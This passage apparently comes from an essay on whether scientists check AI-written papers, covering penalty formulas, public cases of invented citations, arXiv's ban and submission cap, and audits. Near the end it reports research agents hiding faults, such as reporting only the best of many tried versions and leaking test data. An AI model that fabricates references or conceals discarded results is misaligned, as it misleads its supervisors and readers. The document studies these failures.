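An L of 4,000 hours is a fairly high estimate for a typical case. Mongeon and Larivière found that after retractions for misconduct, the median output of innocent coauthors fell by about 32 percentage points more than that of controls. A third of five years' output is a little over a year and a half of work, or about 3,200 hours. A supervising scientist may lose less, while a doctoral student who has to leave science could lose far more. If she puts that loss at 20,000 hours, or ten years of work, a 40-hour check breaks even at the original d of 0.02.

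The formula also leaves out the reward for publishing. Publications influence tenure, promotion and funding, and universities commonly judge researchers by how many they produce, as The Conversation's article describes. This increases what a scientist gives up by checking in two ways.

Checking takes time away from other papers. If the scientist can get a paper out of an agent in ten hours, she could produce four more in the time a 40-hour check takes. The better agents become at producing papers, the more publications she gives up for each one she checks. This loss might matter less if hiring committees stopped counting papers because agents had made them easy to produce.

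The second is that she may have to drop the paper if a check finds a fault. In the example, finding a fault before publication saves her an expected 0.02 × 4,000 = 80 hours. If she then has to drop the paper, and a publication is worth more than 80 hours of work to her, she would have been better off not knowing, even if the check took no time. She gains from finding the fault if she can repair it in less than 80 hours, and an agent might do that in an afternoon. So the incentive to check is stronger for faults that an agent can fix than for faults that force her to drop the paper, though the second kind does more harm to science.

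### Pride, rivals and automated screening

Most scientists would hate to have published something false, even if nobody ever found out. This kind of loss does not depend on d. Suppose that the scientist in the example would give up P hours of work to avoid having a serious fault in print under her name. Then checking pays when

f × k × (d × s × L + P) > c.

With the same numbers as before, the 40-hour check is worth doing if P is more than 320 hours, or eight weeks of work. Many scientists plausibly care that much about a paper they have worked on for two years. The sociologists who found and reported their own coding errors may have been among them. It is less clear that a scientist would care that much about the three-hundredth paper an agent wrote for her. If pride is what makes scientists check, the spillover penalty accounts for little of the checking.

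Rivals raise d for papers that other people want to use. A group that tries to build on an experiment that never took place will probably fail, as The Scientist explains. But a failed replication doesn't show who is at fault, because the second group may have made the mistake. Most papers also attract no such attempt. A scientist with many papers would therefore do best for herself by checking only the few that are likely to attract attention, but the faults in the others would remain.

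Automated screening could have a larger effect because it reaches obscure papers too. Its effect on the author's incentive depends on when it happens. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) reports that the *Science* family of journals already uses software to check references and says it has found no published paper with invented ones. The publisher Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends a paper back to its authors if some references are problematic, and usually rejects it if more than a small proportion are. This gives readers a better paper, but an author who expects it has less reason to look up her references, since the journal will do it for her and the worst likely outcome is a rejection. A sanction at submission, such as arXiv's one-year ban, avoids this problem.

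Screening after publication raises exposure much more clearly. Topaz and colleagues want publishers to screen papers they have already published, and are themselves now screening up to 12 million medical papers from 2020 onwards. A scientist who signs a paper today therefore has to consider the tools that will be available in 2035. If future software can rerun an analysis as easily as today's software can look up a title, d could rise well above 10% for papers that share their data and code. She can reduce that risk by sharing less, unless journals require her to share. The National Academies report recommends that authors keep their original data, and that failure to produce them after doubts arise be treated as possible grounds for retraction.

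National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions* also proposes that journals act much faster, with a target of 25 weeks for resolving most cases. Retractions now come about 2.4 years after publication on average. Speed matters for the incentive because a postdoctoral researcher may have found a permanent job long before a slow journal retracts the paper. But the report also proposes removing the stigma from corrections, so that scientists treat them as a normal part of research. That would probably encourage people to report their own mistakes, but it would also reduce L and so weaken the incentive to check before publishing.

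## What has happened to senior authors of papers with unchecked AI output

Some scientists have lost an official position, a paper or the right to publish in a journal because of unchecked AI output. Most of the public cases involve invented references, which are the easiest fault to prove. We can't estimate from these cases how likely a sanction is, but they give some idea of how severe sanctions are and who receives them.

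### A professor and his doctoral student

In October 2025 the journal *China Population and Development Studies* published a paper on forty years of fertility in Hong Kong. Its first author was a doctoral student at the University of Hong Kong (HKU). The corresponding author, who deals with the journal, was Paul Yip, a professor and associate dean in HKU's faculty of social sciences. At least 20 of the paper's 61 references appeared not to exist, according to The Star's *Journal defends work with fake AI citations amid Hong Kong university probe* (2025).

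Yip apologised for both of them. He said that the student had used AI to help with the references without verifying them, and that he himself learned of the problem only when allegations spread online (VnExpress, *Top-11 global university professor resigns after AI-generated fake citations found*). HKU's investigation confirmed that AI had generated nonexistent references and that the student had not disclosed this (RTHK, *HKU confirms fake AI citations in research paper*, 2025).

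The Standard's *Non existent AI generated references trigger HKU PhD paper investigation* quotes an early notice in which the journal said the errors did not affect the main conclusions or the data. But Yip asked for a retraction, and the journal retracted the paper on 15 December, less than two months after publishing it.

Two days later HKU announced that Yip had stepped down as associate dean and left the research committees of the faculty and the university. HKU counted these departures among its "disciplinary actions and appropriate measures", so it is unclear how voluntary they were. VnExpress wrote in its headline that a professor had resigned, but HKU did not list his professorship among the posts he left. The student still faced disciplinary procedures at that point.

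It is also unclear whether this was a spillover penalty, because the statement, as RTHK quotes it, gives no reason. Yip may have lost his post for the student's use of AI, which was someone else's fault, or for his own failure to check, which is what a spillover penalty is supposed to deter.

A short check would probably have caught the invented references. They made up 20 of the 61, so looking up five at random, which takes about ten minutes, would have had an 87% chance of finding at least one. One of the disputed references even named Yip as a coauthor, and The Standard reports that it was not in the cited journal issue.

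Before the scandal, though, a supervisor in his position might not have thought the check worthwhile. Suppose that looking up every reference takes two hours and catches nine in ten affected papers, and that 1.6% of affected papers lead to a sanction, as in the biomedical audit. If he has no reason to suspect AI use and assumes the biomedical rate of one affected paper in 277, checking is worthwhile only if he would lose about 38,000 hours, or 19 years of work, to a sanction. If he knows that a chatbot supplied the references, and half of such papers contain an invented one, checking is worthwhile if he would lose 280 hours.

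An associate deanship is probably worth more than 280 hours and less than 19 years. So what the supervisor knew about the tool may have mattered more than the size of the penalty. Asking the student would have taken a minute, but it would have worked only if the student answered honestly.

### An apology and no visible sanction

By January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-generated text, had scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It listed 100 invented citations in at least 51 of them, or about 1%. GPTZero had a commercial interest in finding such errors, since another conference had hired it to screen submissions, according to Fortune (2026).

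Kyunghyun Cho, a prominent AI researcher at New York University, coauthored one affected paper. He apologised on LinkedIn and wrote that, as a coauthor, he felt fully responsible for not looking carefully enough, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI가 만든 가짜 논문 인용, 세계 최고 AI 학회도 속았다*. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* also reports the apology. Neither article names the person who used the AI tool or mentions any loss for Cho beyond embarrassment.

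The other papers' authors do not seem to have faced visible sanctions either. NeurIPS rules made authors fully responsible for everything in their papers, whatever tools they used, and gave citations of nonexistent material as an example of what to avoid. But Fortune reports that the conference's board held that such citations do not necessarily invalidate a paper. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (Jessica, 2026), a post on a statistics blog, mocked this mild response.

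The ACL, a major conference on language technology, was stricter. It rejected papers with invented references and required authors to resubmit through the normal process. Every coauthor lost at least that review round, including those who had never seen the reference list.

Cho's apology may have protected his standing, because it showed readers that he took the matter seriously. But the other NeurIPS authors also kept their papers, apparently without apologising in public, so it is hard to tell what difference the apology made.

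### Losing the paper

The journal PNAS retracted a two-author commentary on the ageing brain in July 2026, about nine months after publishing it. According to 李 and 梅, the journal had noticed citations it could not verify. The authors, at Ariel University and Tel Aviv University, admitted that they had used Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed IDs (the numbers a medical database assigns to papers) into formatted references. They had not checked the result. Most of the dozen or so references matched nothing in public databases.

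If the ID numbers were correct, the authors had chosen real papers and the tool replaced them with invented ones. Neither author checked the reference list, perhaps because formatting one looks like a clerical task. They had also used AI to make a figure, against the journal's rules, so the references may not have been the only reason for the retraction. They made their admission jointly, and it is unclear from the account which of them ran Copilot and which might have caught the error. Neither is publicly known to have lost anything besides the paper.

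Researchers at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information voluntarily withdrew a paper about an AI agent soon after publishing it, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. AI had invented eleven of the paper's references. The newspaper mentions no sanction beyond the loss of the paper.

In May 2026, the two editors and the deputy editor of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial about academic freedom in the journal. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* (2026) found that at least nine of its 31 references were to nonexistent articles or had the wrong journal or authors. Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026) reports that the publisher asked for an explanation, found the answers inadequate and retracted the editorial in November.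 Nobody has established that an AI tool invented these references, so the case only shows how a publisher treats authors who cannot account for them.

### A three-year ban

The harshest formal sanction came in South Korea, over a government-funded paper on China's space industry. Korea JoongAng Daily reports errors in 17 of the paper's roughly 40 references, and one source was a Chinese policy document on eye health. The journal retracted the paper, and the National Research Foundation of Korea called it the first confirmed case of AI-assisted misconduct in a paper the foundation had funded that appeared in a nationally indexed journal.

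The researcher called the false references an unintended editing slip but still received a three-year ban, according to the opinion piece *AI시대 연구자의 기본 자세* (2026) on the news site Newspim. In that piece the ban covers only the one journal, while the newspaper describes a ban on journal publications generally. The narrower version is more plausible if the journal imposed the ban, because it can't keep anyone out of other journals. Under that version, the researcher could still submit elsewhere and would lose much less than three years of output.

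A similar explanation was enough for Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden. She denied that references in her book were fabricated and spoke of "ordinary editing mistakes". The allegation was never proven, and the national committee on research misconduct dismissed the case, as Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026) reports.

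### Papers by research agents

All the confirmed cases above involve AI used for references, figures or writing. There seems to be no public case yet of a named scientist losing an office, a journal paper or the right to publish over a faulty paper that a research agent produced. The mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew were closer to agent-produced papers, but the company took responsibility for them and no journal had published them.

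Nicholas Polson, a statistician at the University of Chicago's business school, is probably the nearest individual case. By 26 August 2026, 258 papers had appeared under his name that year on SSRN, a platform for papers that have not been peer reviewed. *1个月写104篇论文，这位终身教授的产出速度吓到同行* (李 and 安, 2026) reports that he had posted 104 of them in August. That is about four a day, and many ran to dozens of pages. Checking each August paper for 40 hours would take about two years of full-time work.

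Vadim Sokolov of George Mason University, who coauthored more than 100 of the papers, denied that the authors had simply typed a prompt and uploaded the result. He said that many papers had started from existing ideas, notes, derivations, code or drafts, and that AI had then helped repeatedly with the research and writing. He conceded that some papers might contain errors and that the authors had not always disclosed how much they used AI. By his account, humans were involved at many stages, so the papers do not clearly count as agent-produced, although some may have come close.

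SSRN removed 257 papers and froze the accounts that had uploaded them. A spokesperson said the main reason was the unusual pattern of submissions, not the missing disclosures, according to Infobae's *Un profesor publicó más de 200 textos académicos en nueve meses* (2026). Polson told The Washington Post that AI made much of the heavy work easier, and he attributed the criticism partly to jealousy. The university still listed him as a professor and had scheduled him to teach that autumn, according to World Journal's *9個月發200多篇論文 芝大教授爆AI爭議 驚人產量遭質疑*. The article also notes that there was no evidence of fabrication across the 257 papers.

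This case supports the suspicion that a scientist with hundreds of unchecked papers can lose them all at once. But SSRN reacted to the number of papers rather than to a fault in any one of them, so checking them more carefully might not have saved them. Such a sanction gives scientists a reason to post fewer papers or to post them more slowly. SSRN's action also affected Sokolov, whose joint papers with Polson disappeared too.

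### Who paid more, and whether owning up helped

Only the Hong Kong case clearly separates a senior author from a junior one who used the AI tool. We know that the professor gave up an administrative post, but we don't know what the student lost. If the disciplinary procedures ended the student's doctorate, the student lost more than the professor. Citation studies, in which eminent authors tend to lose less, would miss the end of a doctorate completely.

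A senior author's post was at stake, which is encouraging for the incentive to check because he had the authority to ask for a check. HKU scrutinized the professor even though the student was the one who used AI. These accounts hardly mention the middle authors, who may have had no say over the references.

The table compares how authors responded with what they are known to have lost.

| Case | How the authors responded | Known losses |
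|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | Apologised after allegations online | The paper, the associate deanship and committee seats; student's case open |
| Cho | Apologised publicly | None visible |
| PNAS | Admitted not verifying the references | The paper |
| Korean institute | Withdrew the paper soon after publication | The paper |
| Education editorial | Gave the publisher an inadequate explanation | The editorial |
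| Chinese space industry | Called it an editing slip | The paper and a three-year ban |

Yip and the PNAS authors admitted fault, but Yip still lost office and the PNAS authors still lost their commentary. As far as is known, the editors who could not explain their references lost no more than the PNAS authors, who could. The venue seems to have mattered more than the apology, since authors lost a paper over an invented reference at PNAS but apparently faced no penalty for one at NeurIPS.

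But these cases are a poor test of owning up early, because most of the authors responded only after someone else had found the problem. The Korean institute's researchers may be an exception. Authors who found an invented reference themselves and sent the journal a correction would probably not have made the news.

Concealing AI use may be worse than the original fault. Santiago Schnell, the provost (chief academic officer) of Dartmouth College, resigned and left the college in October 2026. NHPR's *Dartmouth provost resigns after review finds undisclosed AI use* (2026) reports that a faculty-led committee found he had broken disclosure rules and was "not forthcoming about his AI use", but recommended no disciplinary action. His lawyer disputes the review's fairness, according to IBTimes UK's *Ivy League Official Who Warned Against AI Cheating Resigns*.

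The committee's findings were about disclosure rather than unchecked output, so checking the AI's work more carefully would not have helped him. The committee cleared him over a paper he had written with others and faulted him only for his own conduct, so this was not a spillover penalty either.

### The cases that never become public

For every author described here, there must be many others who never had to explain the unchecked AI output in their papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) conservatively estimates that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 invented citations.

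Journalists are also more likely to write about a dean, a famous AI researcher or a journal's own editors than about an unknown postdoctoral researcher whose paper has the same faulty references. Senior authors may therefore appear to be penalised more heavily than they usually are. The reports also miss private losses, such as a contract that a laboratory does not renew. Korean institutions have had 205 papers retracted over AI-generated material since 2023, according to Korea JoongAng Daily, which describes a personal sanction in just one case. There may have been other sanctions that nobody announced.

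Successful checks usually leave no public record. Topaz's near miss with an invented reference became public only because he talked about it, including in CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*.

Publicity could still strengthen the incentive to check, since scientists act on the risk they perceive. A professor who reads about Yip may greatly overestimate her own chance of losing a post and start looking up her students' references, though others who followed the NeurIPS case may conclude that nothing will happen to them.

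## Rules that punish every named author for unchecked AI output

When colleagues cite a scientist less after a scandal, they each act alone and guess who was to blame. A journal or preprint server can instead decide in advance whom to punish. Under joint liability, it punishes every named author for a fault, whoever caused it.

A rule that punishes every named author could matter more for agent-produced papers than for others. Readers may blame the agent and leave the scientist's reputation almost untouched, but the rule applies regardless of what readers think. In the exposure formula, f × d × s × L, joint liability sets s, the author's share of the blame, to 1 for everyone on the byline, so neither being eminent nor adding coauthors reduces an author's penalty.

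### arXiv's ban

arXiv, the server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, announced a rule of this kind on 14 May 2026. Thomas Dietterich (2026), who chairs its computer science section, wrote on X that everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, however the authors produced them. If a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check the output of a language model, arXiv bans them for a year. After that, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will post them.

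Dietterich gave two kinds of evidence: a reference to a paper that does not exist, and a comment the model left in the text, such as an offer to revise a summary or an instruction to replace the illustrative numbers in a table with real ones. Authors may use AI if they disclose it.

Before arXiv imposes the ban, a moderator has to flag the paper and a section chair has to confirm the evidence, and authors can appeal, according to ETV Bharat (2026). Dietterich told Nature that arXiv had already been punishing breaches of its code of conduct, but had only recently standardised the sanctions for careless AI use and was publicising them as a deterrent. The channel was an odd choice for that purpose, because the announcement was a thread on X rather than a formal page on arXiv's site, as the librarian Aaron Tay points out.

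The prior peer review requirement seems milder in practice than in the thread. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv imposes it "in a number of cases", depending on the reason for the suspension, and typically lifts the requirement after three peer-reviewed papers.

Dietterich wrote in his thread that each author is responsible, but he did not say explicitly that the ban falls on each of them. Sigurðsson came closer to saying this when he said that arXiv typically holds all coauthors jointly responsible if they agreed to be listed. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich had asked Dietterich what would happen if a stranger put Kontorovich's name on a worthless paper. Sigurðsson said that adding someone without their knowledge is itself serious misconduct, which arXiv would generally refer to the institutions concerned.

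Physics collaborations with thousands of authors are an exception. arXiv would not suspend them all, but would leave the collaboration to find and punish the member who posted the paper without clearance. Sigurðsson said this had happened several times, and that outsiders had also listed a collaboration without telling it. The exception is sensible because a collaboration can find out who was at fault much more easily than arXiv can.

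It is unclear how many people arXiv has banned. The Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻 (2026), relaying a report in Nature, writes that arXiv banned a batch of authors in May over invented references, but gives no number. This claim may be a loose description of the announcement. Without a count, scientists can't estimate their risk of being banned, and researchers can't test whether the rule works.

### What conferences and publishers do

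The Next Web called arXiv's ban the first formal penalty by a major preprint platform for this kind of paper. Conferences already had rules, but their sanctions mostly affect only the paper in question. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) treated invented references as a breach of its code of ethics in its 2026 round and rejected papers containing them without review. NeurIPS and the ACL also made authors responsible for everything they submitted, though they handled invented references very differently.

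Wiley's platform screens submissions for faulty references, according to a British Educational Research Association statement quoted in *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* (Grove, 2026). The editors of the association's journals then decide whether to reject the paper or ask for corrections. The journals had removed 19 papers the month before.

| Venue | Sanction for invented references | Whom it affects |
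|---|---|---|
| arXiv | One-year ban, often followed by compulsory peer review | Every author who agreed to be listed |
| ICLR | Rejection without review | All authors, through the paper |
| ACL | Rejection, with resubmission through the normal process | All authors, through the paper |
| NeurIPS | Possible breach of the rules, but no visible sanction in the cases from January 2026 | Nobody, as far as is known |
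| Education journals on Wiley's platform | Correction or rejection, at the editor's discretion | All authors, through the paper |

A rejection is also a kind of joint liability, since every author loses the publication. But it is a weak deterrent for someone who uses a research agent. If she spent ten hours on a paper and the conference rejects it, she loses those ten hours and perhaps some months of waiting. She would also have had no publication if she had not submitted it, so she risks little by submitting unchecked work.

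A ban is different because it also blocks her other papers, so someone who planned to post twenty papers a year loses much more than someone who planned to post two. The scientist with hundreds of papers in the earlier example had less reason to check each one because she could lose her reputation only once. A ban partly corrects this because L, the full loss, grows with the number of papers she had hoped to post. She can still publish in journals, though, and being absent from arXiv may do little harm to a paper in a good journal.

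### Coauthors who could not have checked

Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, thinks the ban is far too harsh. He told Grove that an invented reference deserves a speeding ticket, not the death penalty. In economics, several coauthors pass a draft back and forth, errors get in, and some coauthors' time is worth thousands of dollars an hour. Making each of them check every citation or risk a ban seems to him a poor use of their time.

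David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University who works on research integrity, replies that references are very easy to check, and that authors who don't bother to check them can't be trusted to have examined their data. Stephen Vainker, a teacher and independent researcher who has reported suspected fake references in education journals, calls a one-year ban lenient.

Sanders and Vainker have the better argument about whether coauthors are able to check. arXiv's examples are all visible in the manuscript, which every author should have read before approving it. A coauthor needs no raw data or special training to notice a request for real numbers in a table. The rule therefore largely meets the second premise, that the loss falls on people who were able to check. A coauthor could still be penalized for references that the person uploading the paper added after the others had approved it.

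Miller's point about wasted time is stronger. Suppose that a chatbot supplied a paper's references and that half of such lists contain an invented one. Suppose also that looking up the references takes two hours and catches nine in ten affected papers, and that each author would lose 500 hours of work to a ban. Checking then saves a coauthor time on average if the chance of a ban for an affected paper is above 0.9%. If five coauthors all respond to the rule, they will do the same job five times, even though the first check leaves only a tenth of the risk and so makes a second check worth only a tenth as much.

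A coauthor who doesn't suspect AI use, like the professor in Hong Kong, has much less reason to look for unchecked AI output. Her more useful response to the rule is to ask her coauthors whether they used a chatbot.

### Whether arXiv can enforce the rule

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can keep up with the number of cases. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), he cites an estimate by Zhao and colleagues that thousands of manuscripts with invented references will appear on arXiv every year. Staff would have to judge each case and answer the appeals. If they pursue only a few, the risk of punishment may be too low to change authors' behaviour.

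The numbers support him. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, and fewer than 300 volunteer moderators handle about 1,000 papers a day. If 1% of those submissions contained an invented reference, the rate found among the NeurIPS papers, there would be about 400 cases a month. The true share could be higher. GPTZero, which scanned the NeurIPS papers, also sampled 300 ICLR submissions and found at least one invented reference in 50 of them. The same rate at arXiv would mean about 6,700 cases a month. That is probably near the upper end, because GPTZero sells detection tools and submissions are presumably worse than accepted papers.

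Joint liability makes enforcement more work. With four authors per paper, 400 cases would produce 1,600 bans, and each author could appeal on different grounds, such as never having agreed to be listed or not having seen the final version.

Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin, who researches paper mills, supports the ban anyway, because academia has plenty of rules and few ways to enforce them. She sees it as aimed mainly at paper mills. Patchy enforcement might deter a business that depends on posting many papers, but a paper mill can open new accounts or use other people's names. Established scientists can't easily do that, so the ban may affect them more than it affects paper mills.

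Patchy enforcement can also be unfair. One critic on X predicted that arXiv would spare well-known people from the rule. Dietterich accepted that moderators and the software that selects papers for scrutiny could be biased, and he invited researchers to study these biases.

### Careless traces and hidden faults

The ban punishes authors only when they leave evidence of not checking, so it can miss others who also failed to check. Dietterich defends it by asking what else authors have missed if they miss such simple things. This is reasonable as long as careless authors leave evidence, but they can remove it without examining the results.

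Suppose that supervising scientists post 1,000 unchecked papers, of which 300 contain an invented reference. They then start running their reference lists through a program that finds nine in ten of the affected papers, and they correct those. Only 30 papers still contain an invented reference as evidence of carelessness, so the chance that arXiv could prove carelessness in a given paper falls from 30% to 3%, even though nobody has read any proofs or rerun any code.

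Better agents would have the same effect. Miller predicts that invented references will disappear within a few years or even months. He also thinks they do less damage than a real citation to a paper that claims something different, because they are so obviously wrong. If his prediction is right, the ban will soon catch few people, mostly users of old tools. Sigurðsson acknowledged part of this problem when he told CERN Courier that detection tools have a short useful life because AI tools improve and users react to what arXiv does.

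The note about illustrative data is a more valuable trace because it suggests that someone may have published made-up results, but it is also very easy to delete.

Authors might also respond by hiding their use of AI, because disclosing it could attract a moderator's attention. So far there is little sign of this in mathematics. In Epoch AI's count, the share of mathematics preprints that acknowledged AI use rose steeply between April and August 2026, and the ban was introduced during that period. Actual use probably also rose quickly, so some authors may have started hiding it, but the ban evidently has not stopped disclosure.

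Natalie Khalil, who founded a company that offers AI peer review, told Nature that a banned researcher will keep working and use another platform. Dietterich replied that platforms need to cooperate, and that the existence of other outlets is no reason for arXiv to host irresponsible work. His argument justifies the ban as a way to protect arXiv's readers, but it doesn't show that the ban makes anyone check AI output.

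### A guarantor, or a list of who checked what

Some medical journals, such as *The BMJ*, already ask for a guarantor, one author who takes full responsibility for the work, had access to the data and controlled the decision to publish. A guarantor rule raises s for one person and can lower it for the others. It mainly prevents everyone from assuming that someone else has checked.

Naming a guarantor works for quick checks but not necessarily for long ones. In the earlier example of five authors and a two-week check, a guarantor would still stand to lose only one week's work, so she wouldn't check. The journal would have to more than double her penalty to make her check. The team might also choose a junior guarantor, who would have no power to demand the data.

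Nobody seems to have tested whether papers with a guarantor contain fewer faults. The closest evidence, from the British and American rules for auditors, is mixed. A scientist who is the only human author on an AI agent's paper is already its guarantor in effect, so a guarantor rule would add little for her.

A statement of who verified what would add more. It might read: "A reran the code from the original logs. B looked up every reference. Nobody checked the proof of the second theorem." A journal could then set s according to what each author claimed to have done. It could penalize B less if the code turned out to be wrong, and A less if she had rerun the code properly but missed a subtle fault. Authors who checked would get some protection, which citation losses can't provide.

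The statement would also raise L for anyone who lied in it, since falsely claiming to have rerun the code is misconduct rather than an oversight. But the journal must let authors admit that nobody checked a part. If admitting this leads to rejection, authors will write that they checked everything, which will make the statement worthless.

There is little direct evidence that signed statements make people more careful. A well-known 2012 paper in PNAS reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed at the top rather than at the bottom. The same researchers later failed to reproduce the result, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021, after outsiders showed that the data in one of the experiments were fabricated.

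### Leniency for authors who report a fault

An author who discovers an invented reference in a paper she has already posted on arXiv can upload a corrected version, but the old one stays public, and the correction might draw attention to a fault that would get her and her coauthors banned. arXiv could promise not to ban authors who correct a paper before anyone complains. This would reduce L for those who come forward and would probably reveal more faults.

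The promise would also weaken the incentive to check before posting if authors could correct their papers later without risk. A deadline, or restricting the promise to the first such correction, would limit this problem. Under a joint liability rule, arXiv could also spare a coauthor who reported the fault against the others' wishes. At present, reporting it would expose her to a ban.

The evidence is encouraging but indirect. In the study by Lu, Jin and others, authors who reported their own errors to journals lost no citations, although most of those errors were probably honest. Some governments are instead starting to penalize retractions. India's main research funder will soon make applicants declare and explain their retractions from the past five years, and the country's university ranking will mark down institutions with many retractions. Sholto David, who has found altered images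 in many papers, told Grove that such penalties may discourage universities from retracting their own bad research. The ranking also extends liability to colleagues who have never seen the retracted paper.

### Random audits of data and code

Audits would raise d, the chance that a fault has consequences. For faults in data or code, d is the weakest term in the formula. In the example from the exposure calculation, a 40-hour check was worth a scientist's time only if at least one fault in ten led to a sanction. A journal could reach that level by auditing one paper in eight, if each audit found 80% of serious faults and every fault found led to a sanction.

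Auditing one in eight of arXiv's September submissions, about 5,000 papers, at 40 hours each would occupy more than 1,200 people full-time. Funders and smaller journals could manage audits more easily. They could also focus on prolific authors, auditing one paper from each and the rest only if that one fails. A scientist with 500 unchecked papers would then risk all of them at once.

Research agents could make audits easier, because their code and logs are already digital and another program can rerun much of the work. Khalil suggests that preprint servers use tools to test whether a paper's code reproduces its results. Dietterich says that arXiv is testing some moderation methods based on language models, but that these are far from ready for use.

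Some of the best evidence on audits comes from a field experiment on road building in Indonesia. *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), by the economist Benjamin Olken, compared villages with the usual 4% chance of a government audit with villages that were certain to have one. Guaranteed audits reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. Encouraging villagers to monitor the projects themselves had little effect on average, and helped only where free-riding was limited. The results suggest that an outside audit can succeed where mutual monitoring fails, although corruption differs from carelessness in research and no journal will audit every paper.

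### Caps on submissions

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each author to two new papers per calendar month, with no more than three under consideration at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, describes the cap as a stopgap while arXiv works out what good practice with advanced AI tools looks like. Submissions had doubled in two years. According to Gault (2026), arXiv had previously limited individual authors at moderators' discretion.

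A cap changes c, the time that a check takes away from other things, but doesn't directly change f, d, s or L. A scientist who checks one paper gives up others she could have produced in that time, but only if she has somewhere to post them. Once she has used her two slots, checking no longer reduces the number of papers she can post on arXiv. The Russian outlet The Insider reports that rejected papers also count towards the limit, so a careless submission can now waste a slot, which gives her another small reason to check it first.

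The cap still allows a lot of unchecked work. Two papers a month is 24 a year, and checking each for 40 hours would take about half a year of full-time work. The cap is also easy to avoid, because a joint paper counts only against the person who uploads it. Victor Galitski of the University of Maryland warns that coauthors can take turns uploading, according to 澎湃新闻. A group of five could post 120 papers a year, each listing all five as authors.

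SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, has a looser limit of one paper per author per week. Its director, Philip Cohen, says there are sometimes good reasons to upload three papers at once, but a rapid series is usually a sign of AI slop. Sigurðsson concedes that arXiv's cap delays some good papers, and nearly 4,000 submissions were waiting for release in October.

The US National Institutes of Health introduced a similar limit in September 2025, of six grant applications per principal investigator per year. Some investigators had submitted very large numbers of applications, in one case more than 40 in a single round, and the agency suspected that AI had written some of them. Few investigators had been submitting more than six a year, so the limit probably affects only the extreme cases. We also can't tell yet whether it leads to more checking, since applicants can still submit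 six applications without reading them.

arXiv's cap may work better together with its ban than either would alone. Authors who want to get round the cap need coauthors with unused slots, and each of those coauthors risks a year's ban if the paper contains an invented reference. Someone asked to lend her name and her slot to a paper she had no part in would have a good reason to read it first, or to refuse.

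## Checking and rubber-stamping by scientists who supervise agents

The fourth premise is that scientists who sign agents' papers respond to the risk by checking the papers. They would need to look for faults and be able to find them. No published study seems to have recorded what such scientists examined before they signed. There is better evidence on how hard the faults are to find, and some on how programmers, pilots and radiologists behave when a machine does much of the work and they are responsible for the result.

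### What counts as rubber-stamping

Rubber-stamping means approving a paper without a check that could have changed the decision. A scientist who only proofreads the manuscript can't discover that the agent left out half of the data. Reading the logs could reveal the omission, but the scientist is still rubber-stamping if they would submit the paper regardless of what they found. Time spent is a poor measure of checking, because someone can polish the prose for ten hours and still rubber-stamp the analysis.

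A scientist can check a paper for one fault and approve it without checking for another. Suppose an agent's paper reports 40 results for a new way of reading medical scans, but the agent tried 20 versions of the method and wrote up only the one that scored best.

A scientist who reads only the manuscript may notice a conclusion that doesn't follow, or an older method that the agent should have compared with its own. If she would hold the paper back for either problem, she has checked its reasoning. But she can't learn about the other 19 versions from the manuscript, so she has rubber-stamped the choice of results.

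A scientist who reruns the code and gets the same numbers knows the agent didn't make them up. But the rerun will repeat any mistake in the code, so she has to read the code to find it. Even then, if the agent tried 20 versions and kept one, the final script may contain no trace of the other 19.

A scientist who samples one result in ten picks four of the 40 at random and traces each from the raw data to the table. If one result is wrong, she has a 10% chance of picking it. If ten are wrong, she has about a 70% chance of picking at least one. If a fault affects everything, such as an error in loading the data, any result she traced would lead her to it. Sampling is therefore a real check, though a weak one against an isolated error.

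Scientists can also delegate checking without rubber-stamping. A scientist who can't read code may reasonably ask a statistician to audit it, provided the statistician has access to the files and can stop the paper. If the statistician only skims the abstract, both the scientist and the statistician have rubber-stamped the paper.

Trust based on a track record is harder to judge. A scientist might check an agent's papers thoroughly, find nothing wrong and then start checking only some of them. But she would need 59 sound papers in a row to be 95% confident that fewer than one in twenty has a serious fault, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Those checks would take more than a year of full-time work at 40 hours each. The record would also be weaker evidence about a new version of the agent or a different kind of problem.

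Finally, a real check can still miss errors. Topaz looked up all of his references but did not catch an invented one. Readers of a retraction notice could not have told him apart from an author who never checked.

### Faults that the finished paper hides

Readers used to be able to take a clear and thorough manuscript as a sign of months of work. Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that generative AI has ended this connection and that reviewers should mostly disregard the prose. A supervising scientist likewise can't tell from the writing in her agent's drafts how much work went into them.

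In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two open-source research agents, Agent Laboratory and Sakana's *The AI Scientist-v2*, for hidden faults. They made up a puzzle, so it could not have been in any model's training data. In the puzzle, a program has to classify strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule.

One fault they looked for was data leakage, in which information from the data reserved for the final test gets into the training and makes the test score too high. To detect it, they secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so that even a perfect method should score only about 80% or 70%.

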